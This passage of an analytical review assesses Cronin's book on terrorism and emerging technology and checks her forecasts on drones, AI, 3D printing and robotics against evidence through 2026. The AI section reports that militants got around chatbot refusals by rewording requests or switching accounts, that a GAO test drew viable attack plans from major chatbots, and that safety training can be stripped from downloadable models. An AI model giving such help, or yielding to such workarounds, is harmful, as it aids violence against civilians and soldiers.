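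Cronin's earlier work supports her on one point, since it shows that she does not think all American uses of force are benign. In January 2020, after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Cronin (2020) argued in *The Age of Open Assassination* that the strike weakened a ban on assassination that protects powerful countries. But in the same article she calls the American drone campaign "a real-time global demonstration for every rogue state or underdog". If weaker actors learn from what governments do, then an explanation of how these weapons spread should include state violence, which makes it harder to set state behavior aside as a separate subject.

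Avant also argued that nearly all the traits on Cronin's list make a technology good for peaceful purposes too. The same cheap, simple tools connect climate activists and made it possible to build apps to contain COVID-19. Cronin's reply does not address this directly. The book acknowledges the benefits and calls innovation "the engine that drives human progress", but a regulator still could not use the list to decide which products to restrict, because it fits both useful and dangerous ones.

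Avant and Cronin also disagreed about who should regulate the technologies. Avant wanted more attention to bodies such as the Global Network Initiative, which brings companies, civil society groups and academics together to limit repression and violence online. She warned that narrow interests can capture governments, and that clumsy rules can push well-meaning people into breaking the law. Cronin answered that she was not writing about internet governance. Many of the technologies she covers do not depend on the internet; quadcopters, for example, use radio waves. She added that her colleague Laura DeNardis had already written the book Avant seemed to want.

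That is fair about the internet, but Avant's point was broader. If companies and outside groups can help limit the misuse of online services, they might also help limit the misuse of drones or 3D printers. Cronin mentions several organizations that work on robotics and AI, including the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but doesn't explain what they have achieved or how governments should work with them.

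The end of the book disappointed other reviewers for more practical reasons. Ormsbee thought the book lost "a lot of steam" in its final three chapters, where long passages on microchips and the pace of technological change had little to do with the thesis. He wanted fewer digressions and more "actionable recommendations". Howes called the conclusion the weakest part, although she considered its list of traits valuable. Avant agreed with Cronin that regulation need not strangle innovation, but wrote that saying so "is not enough" when policymakers lack technical knowledge.

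Hammes contrasts the European rules on dynamite that encouraged Cronin with the record of the United States, which failed to regulate it and where the attacks continued. He saw that this fed an old debate over whether to treat the symptoms or the cause. Europe restricted dynamite while the United States eventually addressed the grievances behind the attacks, and bombings declined in both places. The comparison doesn't show how much the European rules achieved, because Europe was also building up international police and intelligence cooperation, which Stiles says Cronin considered essential.

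Governments at first hesitated to restrict dynamite, partly because railroads needed it, but according to Your Undivided Attention, wealthy railroad companies eventually drove its regulation. Unlike the railroads, which had their own reasons to want rules, today's social media companies tend to resist them. Cronin would have to give technology companies a reason to want rules by threatening their profits, which suggests that her proposal will need strong enforcement.

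Defensive measures can do damage too. Hammes wrote in September 2020 that two decades of hardening the United States against terrorism had contributed to over-militarized police forces, which were now confronting mass protests in American cities.

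## How have the book's predictions about drones and AI held up?

Cronin's forecasts include no dates or amounts, so a few striking cases could seem to confirm almost any of them. A fairer test is to decide first what would count against them. Her prediction that terrorists would make more use of five technologies, from small drones to facial recognition, would look wrong if use had stayed flat since 2019. It would also look weak if only government-armed groups had used the technologies, because her theory is about products anyone can buy. Her other main prediction, that non-state actors were unlikely to get "full" AI, would fail if an armed group had used a weapon that picked and attacked targets by itself.

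Cronin made these forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Even the paperback, with its new epilogue, had come out ten months earlier.

### Drones

Cronin's forecast about drones has held up best. Cubukcu (2024), writing for the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center (GTTAC), which compiles data for the US State Department, counted 810 drone attacks by non-state groups from 2018 to September 2024, which killed about 1,300 people. The number of attacks rose steadily, then jumped after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets* (2024), a research note in the journal *Perspectives on Terrorism*, puts the total higher, at 1,122 incidents in places as far apart as Mexico and Myanmar. The totals probably differ because GTTAC counts an attack as terrorism only if it falls outside the laws of war, while most of the attacks in the research note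 had military or other well-defended targets.

Drones still account for a small share of terrorism. GTTAC counted more than 8,000 terrorist incidents in 2018 and more than 10,000 in 2020. If other years had similar totals, the 810 drone attacks it recorded over nearly seven years make up between 1 and 2 percent of incidents. In 2024, GTTAC recorded 1,852 incidents in Israel alone, more than twice its worldwide total of drone attacks since 2018. Drones' share has probably grown since then, because drone use in Africa has risen quickly.

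Drone attacks don't seem to be unusually deadly either. Cubukcu's figures average 1.6 deaths per drone attack. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *2026 Global Terrorism Index Briefing* (2026) counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 terrorist attacks of all kinds in 2025, or 1.9 per attack. The two databases define terrorism differently, so the comparison is rough. The institute's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026) also reports that worldwide deaths from terrorism fell to their lowest level in a decade, but it lists terrorists' growing use of drones among the reasons the improvement may not last.

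A bigger problem for Cronin's theory is that Cubukcu attributes more than 70 percent of the 810 attacks to groups backed by Iran, including 326 to the Houthis in Yemen. These groups modify civilian drones, but they also fly military models that Iran supplies, such as the Shahed-136, which costs about $50,000 and can travel 1,600 miles. Iran is arming its allies with these models, as Khrushchev did with the Kalashnikov, and they are not products anyone can buy. The attacks by everyone else, fewer than 250 in nearly seven years, are a better test of the theory.

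The best evidence in Cronin's favor comes from West Africa. On December 24, 2024, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), the Islamic State's branch around Lake Chad, attacked a Nigerian base at Wajiroko with four armed drones, injuring at least five soldiers. The Institute for Security Studies' *Lake Chad Basin insurgents raise the stakes with weaponised drones* calls this the first known use of drones in direct combat by a terrorist group in the region.

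A larger assault followed on October 23, 2025. Insurgents with armed drones and heavy weapons attacked four districts of northeastern Nigeria at once and burned a barracks before troops drove them back, according to the army spokesman quoted in Reuters' *Nigerian army repels drone-backed insurgent attacks* (2025). ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), from a magazine published by US Africa Command, identifies the attackers as ISWAP and says they killed five soldiers. The army reported at least 50 attackers dead, according to Premium Times' *Nigerian Military Confirms Fierce Battles, Says Terrorists Used Armed Drones, RPGs* (2025). None of these accounts separates the soldiers killed by drones from those killed by gunfire.

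ISWAP still rarely attacks with drones. ACLED, a conflict-monitoring group, has recorded 16 drone incidents involving ISWAP since 2014, ten of them attacks, according to The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026). JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, uses drones much more often, with over 100 cases of drone violence in three years. A Moroccan think tank cited by ADF counted more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025, 82 percent of them in the last four months of that period.

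The African groups mostly use commercial quadcopters. Don Rassler of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center told ADF that their innovation is "mostly homegrown" and that they can learn from online videos of the war in Ukraine. This closely matches Cronin's prediction, although the groups also help one another. In 2024, authorities in Puntland, in northern Somalia, intercepted five armed commercial drones that the Houthis had sent to militants there.

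In a 2023 article for *War on the Rocks*, Cronin argued that open-source technology and cooperation between government and private companies were the key to Ukraine's resilience. Her account of open innovation therefore now covers a national army as well. An army can buy the same cheap products as militants and has far more engineers to improve them, and militants then copy the improvements.

The Houthis, ISWAP and JNIM are all fighting wars, but in countries at peace the evidence consists mostly of failed plots. In November 2024, the FBI arrested a man in Nashville and accused him of planning to fly a drone carrying explosives into an electrical substation. As in the Ferdaus case, undercover agents had been in contact with him. In October 2025, Belgian police arrested three young people in Antwerp on suspicion of planning a jihadist attack on politicians, including the prime minister. Prosecutors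 said the suspects had a 3D printer and apparently wanted to build a drone that could carry a load.

The Institute for Economics & Peace found that people acting alone committed 93 percent of recent fatal terrorist attacks in the West. Cheap drones ought to help lone attackers most, but the best-known recent one was an Islamic State supporter who used a truck to kill 14 people in New Orleans on January 1, 2025.

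### AI as a planning aid

There is much less agreement about AI. Antonia Juelich, a security researcher at Cambridge University, makes the strongest case that it has already changed how terrorists operate. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) says she interviewed former members of Boko Haram in the summer of 2025 and early 2026. Boko Haram has two rival factions, ISWAP and the older JAS. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the most detailed account of the study, reporting that Juelich interviewed 27 people face to face in northeastern Nigeria over 57 sessions.

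They told her that both factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, repair weapons, design explosives and work out afterward what had gone wrong. Foreign jihadists brought laptops and trained selected commanders, with 30 to 50 people at one session. Each faction set up a special unit to question the chatbots and pass the answers to commanders. When a chatbot refused to help, trained users worked around the refusal or switched accounts. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60. He said it had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

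These interviews are rare evidence, because most research on terrorists' use of AI relies on what they post online. But the interviews can't show how much the chatbots helped. Juelich does not measure this or say that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. A commander could also have learned from the 60 deaths alone to send fewer men. According to ADF, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, while HSToday describes training that continued into 2025. If both are right, some of the testimony is secondhand.

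The study fits Cronin's theory only in part. Chatbots are cheap, simple and easy to get, as her list of traits requires, but ordinary fighters generally could not use them. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders allowed only trusted, trained operators to use them, to keep control. As with the Islamic State's drones, the main beneficiary was a large organization with money, a hierarchy and foreign contacts, not a small group.

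Skeptics ask what a chatbot lets terrorists do that a search engine did not. In the published cases, they find quicker research, translation and propaganda, but little sign of new kinds of attack. They add that terrorists have usually been quick to adopt new means of communication and slow to adopt new weapons.

In a CSIS brief, Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian take a similar view, based on the history of earlier technologies and on published cases. They predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". They argue that violence is difficult and that a chatbot cannot supply the practice, money or trust that a complicated attack requires. One of their examples is the November 2025 bombing in Delhi. Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect used ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket, but he also used YouTube, so it is hard to know what the chatbot added.

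Attackers in countries at peace have also used chatbots. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. Clara Broekaert and Lucas Webber found that plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly in 2025, according to a summary of their research in Small Wars Journal. Some increase was likely even if AI gave attackers no advantage, because many more people were starting to use it.

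In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators asked for them. Juelich opens her article with this finding. The result is good evidence that the companies' safeguards can fail, but it does not show that an amateur could carry out the plans.

Juelich shows that a major terrorist group uses AI widely, while the skeptics doubt that such use has had large effects, so both could be right. CSIS concedes that even small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks, and Boko Haram is such a group.

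### How scholars use the theory now

In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, an essay for the Hudson Institute, Broekaert and Clarke apply lethal empowerment theory to the New Orleans attack. The attacker scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and rented his truck through a peer-to-peer service. The truck was electric, and they suggest he may have wanted a quiet vehicle to give pedestrians less warning. All these products were easy to get and use.

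The theory explains these choices well in hindsight. Picking out smart glasses and rental apps in advance would have been much harder, because thousands of other consumer products have the same traits. The truck also killed people the same way older trucks did in earlier attacks.

Broekaert and Clarke also describe influences that Cronin's list leaves out. In 2024, Islamic State supporters argued over whether their religion allowed them to use AI tools trained on unbelievers' data. Some blurred the face of an AI-generated newsreader, apparently to respect a ban on creating images of living beings. In June 2025, a magazine published by the group's Afghan branch called the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the statement. Far-right extremists tend to distrust technology companies and prefer tools from their own movement.

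Broekaert and Clarke think some of the alarm about AI goes beyond the evidence. They find little sign that AI-made propaganda has brought the Islamic State a larger audience or more recruits. Its supporters discuss using chatbots for explosives and cyberattacks, but there is no proof that this has led to attacks. When Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter in Vienna in April 2025, they found violent fantasies and questions about explosives in his ChatGPT logs, but no imminent plot. Broekaert and Clarke still expect more attackers to ask chatbots for advice and warn that small gains can add up.

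### Has "full" AI stayed out of reach?

Broekaert and Clarke worry more about downloadable models. People can run these models on their own computers, where no company sees their questions, and skilled users can remove the safety training. By April 2026, some users of the Islamic State's main chat server were recommending such models for privacy. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face in May 2026, all free to download.

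Cronin seems to have used "full" AI to mean fully autonomous machines, so Boko Haram's use of a chatbot to advise a commander does not disprove her forecast. If she meant only the best AI on the market, the forecast was wrong, because Boko Haram was paying for it.

So far, governments have been the main users of autonomous attack drones. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's recognized government had used Turkish-made drones that could attack without a link to an operator. Experts still disagree about whether the drones did so. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones whose software guides the last part of the flight after a person has chosen the target.

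There is no confirmed case of a non-state group using a fully autonomous weapon. ADF states that terrorists have recently used AI drones that found and attacked targets without an operator, but it names no group, place or date. The same article quotes two researchers, Niccola Milnes and Rida Lyammouri, who write that greater autonomy "could emerge over time". They suspect that JNIM has used downloadable AI models to help modify its drones. Broekaert and Clarke want more evidence before accepting this, and they found no clear evidence that the Islamic State has autonomous weapons.

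The forecast has therefore held in its narrow sense, though the technology is now easier to get. Anyone can download autopilot software and programs that recognize objects in aerial images. Broekaert and Clarke suggest that terrorists may find ordinary attack drones more efficient. In that case, the forecast could fail quickly if jamming made ordinary drones much less useful.

Most of the book's more specific warnings have not come true. Broekaert and Clarke say terrorists have not yet used a self-driving car to deliver explosives, although a Finnish security firm claimed in 2018 to have evidence that the Islamic State was considering it. ADF reports that drone swarms also remain beyond extremists' reach.

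### 3D printing, robotics and facial recognition

3D-printed guns have spread slowly. A far-right gunman in Halle, Germany, carried homemade weapons with some printed parts when he killed two people in October 2019, three weeks before Cronin's book went on sale. Several of his guns jammed. Resistance fighters in Myanmar made a largely 3D-printed carbine after the 2021 military coup, when they had few other ways to get guns, but they switched to better weapons as they captured or bought them.

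The clearest example in robotics is a June 2024 attack, recounted by Cubukcu, in which the Houthis badly damaged a commercial ship with an uncrewed boat. Iran supports the Houthis, so the attack is weak evidence of what a small group could do alone.

Facial recognition is the hardest of the five technologies to judge. The closest case is the New Orleans attacker, who used smart glasses to record the streets, but not to identify people. Without a documented attack that depended on matching faces, there is little reason to count this forecast as a success.

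| Forecast | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| More use of small drones | Hundreds of attacks, with rapid growth in the Sahel, but probably 1 to 2 percent of terrorist incidents from 2018 to September 2024 | Correct for insurgencies; mostly failed plots in countries at peace |
| More use of autonomous systems | Drones with some automatic functions are common; full autonomy is unconfirmed | Partly correct |
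| Non-state actors unlikely to get "full" AI | Boko Haram uses leading chatbots; no confirmed autonomous weapon | Correct so far for weapons; wrong if it meant the best AI on sale |
| More use of 3D printing | Guns in Germany and Myanmar, and a printer in the Belgian case | Correct, but on a small scale |
| More use of robotics | Houthi drone boats, apart from aerial drones | Partly correct, with help from a state |
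| More use of facial recognition | No clear case of an attack that relied on it | Unproven |
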